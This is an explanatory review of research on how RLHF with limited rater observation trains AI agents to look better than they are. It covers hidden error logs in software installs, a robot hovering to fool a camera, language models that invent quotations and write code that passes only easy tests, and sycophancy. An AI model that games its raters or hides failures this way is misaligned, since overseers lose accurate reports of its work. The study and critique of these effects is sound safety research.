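$$E^+(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)\big), \qquad E^-(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\; G(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)\big)$$

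Averaging these over a policy's episodes gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. In the robot example, with a belief of 0.8, the figures are:

| Policy | $J$ | $J_{\text{obs}}$ | $\bar E^+$ | $\bar E^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Hover | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than the reference's, meaning that the rater overestimates it more and approves of it more. It shows overjustification if its $\bar E^-$ and $J$ are both lower than the reference's, meaning that the rater underestimates it less but it performs worse.

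Overjustification can do more harm than good, even though informing the rater is usually helpful. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and leave the rest for planning, but spends the whole hour on the explanation. The advisor ends up better informed, but the student gets less out of the meeting.

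Hovering meets both definitions. It is deceptive inflation because it raises $\bar E^+$ from 0 to 0.8 and $J_{\text{obs}}$ from 0.4 to 0.8. It also counts as overjustification because it lowers $\bar E^-$ from 0.1 to 0 and $J$ from 0.5 to 0. The definition of overjustification is therefore broader than its name suggests, since hovering doesn't inform anyone and removes underestimation only by leaving no real grasps to underestimate.

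The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. If a policy $\pi^*$ is truly best but does not have the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, and another policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ has the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$ but is not truly best, then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof is short. The rater can't both overestimate and underestimate the same episode, so $E^+ - E^-$ is always equal to $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over episodes gives

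$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but does worse, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which means that overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down. By definition, more overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that does worse is overjustification.

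Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. They write $\Delta_{\text{eval}}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ for the evaluation error, and find that

$$\Delta_{\text{eval}}(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta_{\text{eval}}(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_{\text{obs}})$$

A worse policy can be rated highest only if the rater's error favours it by at least as much as it falls short in true value. The evaluation error is $+0.8$ for hovering and $-0.1$ for trying, so it favours hovering by 0.9. Hovering's true value is 0.5 lower, so it is rated 0.4 higher than trying.

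In this form, the theorem follows from little more than simple arithmetic. It describes what must have happened if training on ratings led to the wrong policy, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens or how much worse the resulting policy is. It also doesn't imply that the rater must overestimate the trained policy. In one of the paper's appendix examples, the chosen action is better than it looks but still not the best available, because the best action looks the same to the rater as a disastrous one. In another, the trained policy is optimal even though the rater overestimates it.

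### Hidden error messages and needless logs

In Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log file. In the first, the agent installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on such chips. It can attempt this with normal logging or add a standard instruction that discards error messages. If it discards them and the CUDA installation fails, the log looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

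The drivers are worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5, with a further penalty of $r$ if the agent hid the failure. Write $p$ for the chance that the installation succeeds and $p_H$ for the rater's suspicion, on seeing a log that mentions only the drivers, that the agent hid a failure. With $p = 0.5$, $p_H = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the values are:

| Policy | True value $J$ | Apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
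|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors discarded | 3 | 4.5 |

Discarding the errors looks best, although normal logging is better. The two policies differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure then costs 5, while a log without errors costs $p_H(5 + r)$ in the rater's estimate. Hiding therefore pays whenever

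$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is about 0.83, so even a rater who thinks a silent log probably hides a failure would train the agent to hide failures. If the rater minds hiding more, say $r = 5$, the threshold falls to 0.5.

A suspicious rater can solve the problem here, but could not in the robot example. A successful CUDA installation shows up in the log whether or not the agent discarded its errors, so the rater can mark down a log that shows neither errors nor a success without doubting real successes. The robot's rater could not confirm a real grasp from the camera view.

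Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If the installation has less than a one-in-three chance of success, the agent should install the drivers and stop. Suppose the chance is 10%, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4 because they suspect a hidden failure. Attempting CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, both in fact and to the rater, so training selects it. This is called overjustification, because the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, in effect to show that it isn't hiding anything.

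Moderate suspicion doesn't work either. Lang and colleagues prove that when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, ordinary RLHF can't find the right policy, whatever the rater believes. Trying to install CUDA with errors discarded always looks better than stopping, because a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one is obvious.

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The normal log records failures but not successes. The agent can switch on verbose logging, which shows that NumPy is installed but produces a long log that the rater would rather not read. Installing NumPy adds 5 to the reward, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and the long log subtracts $r$. If NumPy doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks there is a probability $p_D$ that the agent installed it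 without the log recording it.

With a 50% chance of success and $r = 1$, quiet installation adds 2 on average, verbose installation adds 1.5 and skipping NumPy adds nothing. Quiet installation is the best policy, but training never selects it. Skipping NumPy earns an apparent $5p_D$ every time, whereas a quiet attempt earns it only when it succeeds and visibly fails otherwise. This is the same structure as hovering and trying. If $p_D$ is above 0.3, the agent skips NumPy and gets credit for it anyway. If $p_D$ is below 0.3, it installs NumPy with the long log. For other values, the switch happens at

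$$p_D = \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5}$$

Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training an agent on a simulated rater's choices. The results matched the theory exactly for CUDA. For NumPy, they matched in all but four settings, where the agent used verbose logging although the theory predicted it would skip the installation.

The same incentives can apply to things the policy does not control. For example, an episode may start in a bad state that the rater can't distinguish from a good one. Training can then favour a policy that gives up a later reward to keep the rater unsure where the episode began. With the values reversed, it can favour a policy that gives up reward to reveal a good start.

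### When a correct model of the rater is not enough

Part of the problem is that ordinary RLHF wrongly assumes the rater saw everything. A natural fix is to give the learning system information about what the rater saw and believed, so that it can take this into account when interpreting the ratings. Lang and colleagues asked how much the system could then learn about the rater's goal from the ratings, given unlimited data and an exactly correct model of the rater.

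Sometimes the answer is too little. In the robot example, suppose the system knows that the rater sees an apparent grasp and thinks there is an 80% chance that it is real. The ratings show that this image is worth 0.8 more than a visible failure. If a failure is worth 0, this gives one equation with two unknowns:

$$0.8\, G(\text{grasp}) + 0.2\, G(\text{hover}) = 0.8$$

One solution is the true goal, which assigns 1 to a grasp and 0 to a hover. Another assigns 0 to a grasp and 4 to a hover, as if the rater preferred hovering but thought it unlikely. Both goals lead to exactly the same ratings, so no number of further ratings from this viewpoint can distinguish them, and a system that settled on the second goal would hover instead of grasping.

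Theorem 5.2 states this in general. A return function $\tilde G$ fits all of the rater's choices if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

Here $c$ is a harmless constant. The kernel, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero under the rater's belief, whatever the rater sees. In the robot example, one such change subtracts 1 from the value of a grasp and adds 4 to the value of a hover. The image, $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$, contains the return functions that can be built by adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these sets the ambiguity. When it contains only zero, the ratings determine the goal.

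The CUDA example has a harmful ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. They are compatible with a goal that puts an enormous value on succeeding while discarding error messages, and an agent trained on that goal would discard them.

One log in the NumPy example could mean that the agent skipped NumPy or that it installed it quietly. The example still has no ambiguity, because the system can work out the value of each. The value of skipping NumPy follows from the rewards for states that also appear in episodes whose logs have only one explanation. The system can then find the value of a quiet installation by subtraction.

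Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a corrected version that knows the rater's beliefs. They tested two settings of each example, with $r = 1$ throughout:

| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected version | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Discards errors | Discards errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Tries CUDA with normal logging | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
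| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

The corrected version reached the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary RLHF in none. Only the two NumPy successes follow from the theory. The theory also predicts an ambiguity in the second CUDA case, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The system received the simulated rater's exact choice probabilities and beliefs, so the experiment mainly confirms the mathematics and doesn't show that anyone could make the correction with real raters.

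Correcting for the rater's beliefs can even make things worse. In one of the paper's examples, two actions look alike and are equally good, while a third is visibly different and better. Ordinary RLHF picks the third. The corrected system is built to account for the rater's inability to tell the first two apart, so it can't rule out goals that put a very high value on one of them and a very low value on the other. If it settles on such a goal, it picks the wrong action.

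### Which assumptions carry the weight?

The warning in the paper's Theorem 4.5 holds whatever the rater believes, but the proposed correction requires knowing those beliefs. Doubts about whether researchers can model human beliefs therefore weaken the correction more than the warning.

The model's rater chooses according to the sigmoid formula, though Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also give an example, with the same structure as the hovering robot, in which no other way of choosing would help. One action reliably produces a certain image, while a better action usually produces the same image but sometimes visibly fails. The reward model has to give the image a single score. If that score is higher than the score for failure, training selects the reliable action, and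 if it is lower, training selects failure, so the better action isn't selected in either case, however the rater chooses.

This also makes the assumption of a single rater with fixed goals less important. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that real datasets usually combine the choices of many people who differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) accounts for some of this variation by estimating both the reward and how closely choices follow it in different circumstances. Such methods can give more weight to the more reliable choices, but hovering will still be rewarded if all the raters watch through the same camera.

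The correction's most demanding assumption is that the system knows the rater's beliefs about entire sequences of states. Nobody watching an agent work on a computer has a probability in mind for every possible history of the machine. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these sequences with features, the higher-level properties a person cares about, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. The rater's belief becomes a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present. This version also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads a whole mathematical proof and still misjudges the feature "correct".

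Telling the system which features of an episode the rater cares about can remove the ambiguity. In the robot example, suppose the system is told that the rater cares only about whether the hand is holding the ball. The apparent grasp earns 0.8 and the rater believes to degree 0.8 that the hand is holding the ball, so holding it must be worth 1. Hovering lacks that feature, so it is worth nothing. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes if the true features of every possible episode can be written as weighted sums of the feature beliefs that raters form from their observations. The robot example works only because somebody has ruled out in advance that the rater likes hovering for its own sake, and that information has to come from somewhere other than the ratings.

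Lang and Forré also show that the belief model doesn't have to be exact. It is enough for the model to represent every combination of goals and ratings that the true one could produce, and to leave no ambiguity of its own. The earlier paper shows that if there is no ambiguity to begin with, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred goal. This guarantee weakens as different goals come closer to producing the same ratings.

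*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines a different kind of mistaken belief. How people judge an action may depend on what they expect the agent to do next, and they may be wrong about that. The paper proves a limit on how much return the trained policy can lose when raters' beliefs differ from the ideal ones. The proof assumes that raters choose without random error and that training fits every choice, so it too describes a simplified case.

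Lang and colleagues also assume unlimited data. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) provides guarantees for limited data when beliefs are computed from a learned, somewhat inaccurate model of the environment. It traces how errors in that model affect the beliefs and then the reward. This answers a statistical question that the 2024 paper left open, but more data can't resolve a true ambiguity, because the competing goals predict identical choices.

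A system that can't identify the goal could still act cautiously. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) studies reward learning when the feedback fits several reward functions equally well. Caution might help in the robot example. Suppose we add only the assumption that grasping and hovering are each worth between 0 and 1. The equation above then implies that a grasp is worth at least 0.75, so trying is worth at least 0.375. Hovering could be worth nothing, so a system that chose the policy with the best worst case would try to grasp. Without the upper limit of 1, hovering could be worth 4 and grasping nothing, so this argument would fail.

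Lang and colleagues also simplify by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the agent can't tell the rater how things went, as a chatbot can. They mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures that person the savings are growing, but they leave such cases out of the analysis. If the agent could report on its own work, it would have another way to influence what the rater believes.

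An AI that had learned its goal perfectly might still hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an AI assistant that works towards the same goal as a person, where each may see only part of the situation. It proves that the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person sees, even when the person acts optimally and there are otherwise equivalent actions that would not interfere. If the person simply reacts to immediate outcomes, the assistant may also need to interfere to learn their preferences, unless they can tell it directly. Hiding information therefore does not always mean that training rewarded the wrong thing, although the two cases may look alike from the outside.

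The environments in the 2024 paper are tiny, with seven states in the CUDA example and a handful of possible logs. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to language-model agents that play roles, answer questions by searching, and shop online, where the evaluator mainly sees the final result and not the steps. They argue that handwritten belief models don't carry over to such open-ended tasks. They also report that several kinds of deception emerged in these agents, which were small by current standards, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. These experiments extend the theory to more realistic tasks, but they don't measure what human raters would have believed, because the monitor and verifier that check the agents are language models too.

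## Does training on human approval make language models more misleading?

Lang and colleagues proved that training on ratings can favour behaviour that only looks good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real models and real people. For two tasks, they trained models on something close to human approval, had people judge answers from before and after the training, and compared those judgments with gold labels. The human evaluation took about 150 hours. Raters approved more of the answers from the trained models, although hardly any more were correct, and they accepted far more of the wrong ones.

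Wen and colleagues presented this work in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. In 2026, ICLR published a critique that found serious faults in part of the training.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy had to pick one and argue for it. The gold labels came from three to five people per question, who answered without a time limit.

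The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. For each problem, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests. Problems had an average of 34 tests each.

Both policies started from small open models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first learned to imitate example answers and were then trained by reinforcement learning on one of three rewards.

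For the reading-comprehension task, Wen and colleagues built two reward models and used each to train a separate policy. They trained the task-specific reward model on 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a 2024 study of AI debate. They trained the general one on 38,716 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

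The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they first ran a pilot to see how raters checked programs. Raters mostly wrote a few tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers designed the reward to imitate this habit. A program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the two that the starting model's programs passed most often.

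This substitute predicted a rater's verdicts almost as well as another rater's verdicts did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so the raters were in effect judging whether a program handled easy cases.

None of the three rewards came from the people who later judged the answers. Each policy was trained on a substitute for human judgement, so it could mislead those people only if the behaviour that earned reward also convinced them.

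### What the raters accepted

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues selected 35 native English speakers from 45 candidates on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, selected from 20 candidates, judged the programs. The researchers dismissed candidates who did badly in a practice round, for example by agreeing with every argument or submitting verdicts that a chatbot seemed to have written.

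The raters judged answers to 250 questions per dataset, without knowing whether the model wrote an answer before or after the training. For each reading question, they had the whole passage on the screen and three minutes, which is enough time to search a 5,000-token passage for a quotation but not to read it. They had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

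| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, whether raters accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Correctness barely changed, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. The paper's abstract gives the largest increases in the false positive rate as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programs, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted over 50% more wrong answers.

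Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so the reading raters did only a little better than chance before the model was trained, and worse than chance after it was trained on the task-specific reward. The scoring may account for some of these errors. Raters stated how confident they were that the answer was correct, and any confidence of 50% or less counted as rejection, so a rater who was unsure about a correct answer was marked wrong.

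The false positive rate rose because raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. If training had only made right and wrong answers equally more appealing, raters would have accepted more wrong answers but also rejected fewer right ones. About half of the reading answers were right, so these effects would have cancelled out and left the error rate unchanged, but it rose. About a third of the programs were right, so if raters had become 14.3 points more likely to accept any program, right or wrong, the error rate would have risen by around 4 points rather than the 14.4 it did.

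The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per setting. If each answer received one verdict, the margin of error on each increase is roughly 13 points. The error rate rose for 71% of raters in the task-specific reward setting, 76% in the general reward setting, and nine of the ten programmers. With so few programmers, the last result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

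### How wrong answers got past the raters

The reading-comprehension model invented evidence even before training, but raters often found it nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its inventions were more convincing. One question was about what redirecting money to open-access journals would do. The starting model defended the wrong answer with vague remarks about publishers' savings. The trained model defended the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, naming economists and giving benefits in billions of dollars. One rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

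The trained model also contradicted itself less. In one case the starting model began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, which raters noticed at once. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers tended to be consistent, and any errors in their reasoning were harder to see. Sometimes it cited real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so even a rater who looked them up would find them there.

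When raters checked programs before the training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test they wrote. After the training, incorrect programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, yet the rater rejected the first and approved the second. We would expect this from the reward, because a program earned full marks by passing two simple tests, and raters also wrote simple tests.

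The programs also became harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled loops and conditions, so raters relied more on testing. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give everyone in a queue the right change. The starting model's program had a line that checked the banknotes of the two previous customers, and raters expected it to fail at the front of the queue, where there are no previous customers. The trained model's program had no such line and passed all five tests the rater wrote, but it was still wrong.

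### Effort, and a control trained on the truth

Wen and colleagues found no sign that raters did worse because they put less work into the trained model's answers. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

To test whether reinforcement learning makes any model more persuasive, regardless of the reward, the researchers trained control models with rewards only for correct answers and programs that passed every test. On a random 160 of the 250 questions, correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the other rewards, so the damage depended on what the reward measured. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the explanations, which were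 so unconvincing that many raters chose "unsure". In the programming task, raters' confidence matched actual correctness better than before.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when its prompt contained a trigger. Their probe did little better than guessing on the programs from the approval-trained model. One explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that this model had no internal distinction between honest and flawed work. It may simply have learned to write code that passes easy tests.

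Wen and colleagues called this kind of result "U-Sophistry", with the U for unintended. In most earlier studies, researchers had made models misleading on purpose, through prompts, special data or rewards that encouraged cheating. Wen and colleagues claimed that their models became misleading through a standard RLHF pipeline that nobody had designed to mislead, and much of the paper's importance depends on that claim.

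### A story cut to a tenth of its length

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They wanted to build on the experiment and began by repeating the reading task with the general reward. As in the published run, training reward rose and accuracy slipped. But the trained models answered about 98% of questions with a single letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues had not known.

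A policy that always answers B is right about half the time, whatever reasons it gives. As long as the policy keeps answering B, training can improve its arguments but not its accuracy.

A likely cause is that the code cut every story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question unambiguously. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not. These are a language model's estimates, but it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full stories, and the first tenth of a story is unlikely to settle most questions about it.

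The reward models had even less information, because they received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned from people's verdicts without access to the stories. It could learn which arguments resembled the ones people accepted, but it could not check an argument against the story. A made-up quotation could therefore score as well as a real one.

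Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper mentions none of this. That is slightly unfair, because a table in the appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the main text never discusses the omission, and readers would naturally assume that a model rewarded for answering questions about a story could read the story.

The programming task had milder problems. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which shortened roughly 30% to 35% of them. It also limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, which could partly explain why raters found the programs hard to read. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programs.

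### The rerun and the reply

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading task and trained again with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 cannot take in such long texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. They also asked the policy to reason before answering, instead of giving the answer first as in the original prompt. Their new prompts describe a system that checks quotations against the story and marks them as verified or unverified.

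They also ran an ablation, which undoes part of a change to see which part mattered. They kept the new model and the new order of reasoning but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that was never given them.

| Run | Policy sees | Reward model sees | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Llama 2) | Start of the story | No story | about 52% → about 50% |
| Repaired (Llama 3.1) | Full story | Full story | 49% → 72% |
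| Ablation (Llama 3.1) | Start of the story | No story | Stayed close to chance |

In the repaired run, reward and accuracy rose together, and the same general reward that had produced persuasive but wrong answers now produced mostly correct ones. The appendix's training curves put the increase in accuracy at 36% to 70%, so the starting point is uncertain, but the improvement is large either way.

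The rerun covers only one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain with the task-specific reward, repair the programming task, or show any answers to people. They cite a tight budget, since one run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. Without a human study, we do not know whether the 28% of answers that are still wrong would be easier or harder for people to catch than before.

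Wen and colleagues replied that both features were realistic. They wrote that popular reinforcement learning software commonly truncates texts, and that many companies may not be able to afford training on long ones, though the leading laboratories may. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to simulate people who lack the time to check every answer against a long document. They also argued that intention is a matter of degree. They still called the result unintended, but accepted that others could draw the line elsewhere.

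The reply is reasonable about raters, who often lack the time to open the source, but it describes less accurately what the reward model imitated. As Chandna and colleagues point out, the human judges in the debate study also lacked the full story, but a tool showed them which quotations were real, and in some versions they could question the debater or hear the other side. The reward model had the judges' verdicts but not the information behind them. Even Wen and colleagues' own raters, who had three minutes and the passage, did somewhat better than chance on the starting model's answers.

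The argument about truncation is less convincing. A company may well cut long texts to save money, but if it cut them so severely that its model couldn't answer the questions it was given, it would probably notice. The experiment is a useful warning about careless pipelines, but much weaker evidence about competent ones.

### What happens when the source of reward cannot check?

The reading task may instead show what happens when whoever gives the reward cannot check the answer, a more charitable interpretation that is close to what Wen and colleagues argue in their reply. On this interpretation, the reward model was in the same position as the person watching the robot hand from a single camera. It could score how well an argument appeared to support an answer, and training improved that appearance.

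The policy in this experiment could not check the answer either. It usually had no way of finding the right answer, and the task did not allow it to decline. The robot in the earlier numerical example, by contrast, could have grasped the ball half of the time, but training led it to hover instead. The experiment therefore shows a model becoming more persuasive when it could improve almost nothing else, but it does not show that training led it to give a convincing falsehood in place of a truth it could have found.

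The ablation also fits poorly with both this reading and the critics' own explanation. With the newer model, the policy again saw only the start of each story and the reward model saw none of it, but by the critics' own measure, reward hacking did not return. Chandna and colleagues write that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but the older model, or the habit of answering before reasoning, must also have contributed. They did not separate those two changes.

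Their measure may also miss some reward hacking, because it counts only cases where training reward rises while accuracy falls. In the original run, accuracy fell by about two points, from slightly above chance to chance. In the ablation, it stayed near chance. If training reward rose in both, as it seems to have done, both policies learned to score well with the reward model without learning to answer the questions. The difference between "reward hacking" and "no reward hacking" may then be a small change in an accuracy that never moved far from 50%. Only human judgments of the ablation's answers could show whether those answers had become more misleading, and nobody collected any.

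Neither team ran a better test, which would give the whole story to the policy but not to the reward model. The result is hard to predict because it depends on whether true answers are easier to argue for. A reward model that can't check quotations may still score true answers higher if real quotations make a better case than invented ones, but it will score invented ones higher if they can always be made to fit better. A system that marks unverified quotations makes true answers more likely to be rewarded, and if Chandna and colleagues kept theirs running in the ablation, the reward model still had a little information about the story.

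An experiment at Google DeepMind comes closer to this test, although its judge is an AI model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model read each solution and judged eight times whether the final answer was right, and the average of these verdicts was the reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

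Here the policy had all the information it needed and could do better than its judge, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy rose to a peak of about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Training on the correct answers reached about 77%. So a policy capable of being right can still drift towards being convincing instead, at least when its judge lacks skill. The early improvement suggests that an imperfect judge can be useful for a while, but without gold labels a developer can't tell when to stop training.

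The critique weakens Wen and colleagues' claim about standard practice more than it weakens their human data. Faults in the training do not change how 45 people judged the results. The raters had the full passage or a working program and were paid to be right, yet they accepted many more of the wrong answers after the policies were trained. The policies had learned from substitutes for human judgement, and what they learned also worked on real people. That was not guaranteed, because a trick that raises an automatic score often looks absurd to a human reader. An early summarisation model, for example, scored well on a standard automatic measure with summaries that people could barely read.

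The paper doesn't specify whether the control models trained on the same shortened texts. If they did, the control results show that missing information alone did not make answers so misleading, and that the reward also had to favour answers that looked right. The reading control's gain in accuracy would also mean that the shortened stories left something to learn.

The programming result is probably the better evidence for the broader worry. Most problem descriptions were complete, so the model could usually succeed honestly, and the reward was a real but incomplete check of its work. However, this experiment had the fewest raters, and its reward came from two tests rather than human approval. It shows that training against a limited check produces work that passes limited checks by people, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

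### Later evidence

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a corrected version of the experiment that trains a model on hired raters' judgements and then measures the effect on other people. Newer studies cover parts of the question.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse mathematically when training makes a model agree with users more. Whether it does depends on a covariance, a measure of how strongly agreement and reward go together in the starting model's answers. The idea is easy to work out for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Suppose that training makes each answer $y$ more or less likely according to its reward $r(y)$:

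$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\lambda$ measures how hard we train. This is the ideal result of RLHF when it includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If a share $p$ of the starting policy's answers has the feature, that share begins to change at the rate

$$p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}})$$

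where the two averages are the mean rewards of answers with and without the feature. The feature becomes more common whenever answers that have it score higher on average. For example, suppose that 20% of answers endorse a user's mistaken belief and that each of them scores exactly 1 point more than the rest. At $\lambda = 1$, about 40% of answers will endorse it.

Training can therefore multiply misleading answers even if raters reward them only slightly or inconsistently. The formula also implies that this kind of training can only amplify what the starting policy sometimes does, since a behaviour with $p = 0$ stays at zero. That fits the reading experiment, where the starting model was already inventing evidence. Shapira and colleagues also work out when a bias in raters' choices creates such a gap in reward. Their result concerns the direction in which training pushes the model, and real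 training runs can depart from the ideal formula.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares the wording of an AI assistant's answers before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the answers received the evaluators' highest rating, a sharp increase. But on a benchmark called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. On a benchmark of political neutrality, the increases were smaller, between about 4% and 10%. The effect is in the same direction as the one Wen and colleagues found, but the paper measures how often misleading language occurs, not whether readers come away with false beliefs.

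The most recent study with human participants, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found no effect from its preference training. The researchers were trying to make an 8-billion-parameter model persuasive. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing persuasive tasks, and then on persuasive arguments. In the experiment, 835 Americans stated their views on ten political issues, read a text on each, and stated their views again. The training on persuasive arguments increased the shift in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations.

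A third stage used preference training to teach the model to favour the more effective of two arguments for the same claim, based on data from an earlier Anthropic experiment that had measured how far arguments moved people's opinions. This added only 0.03 standard deviations, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

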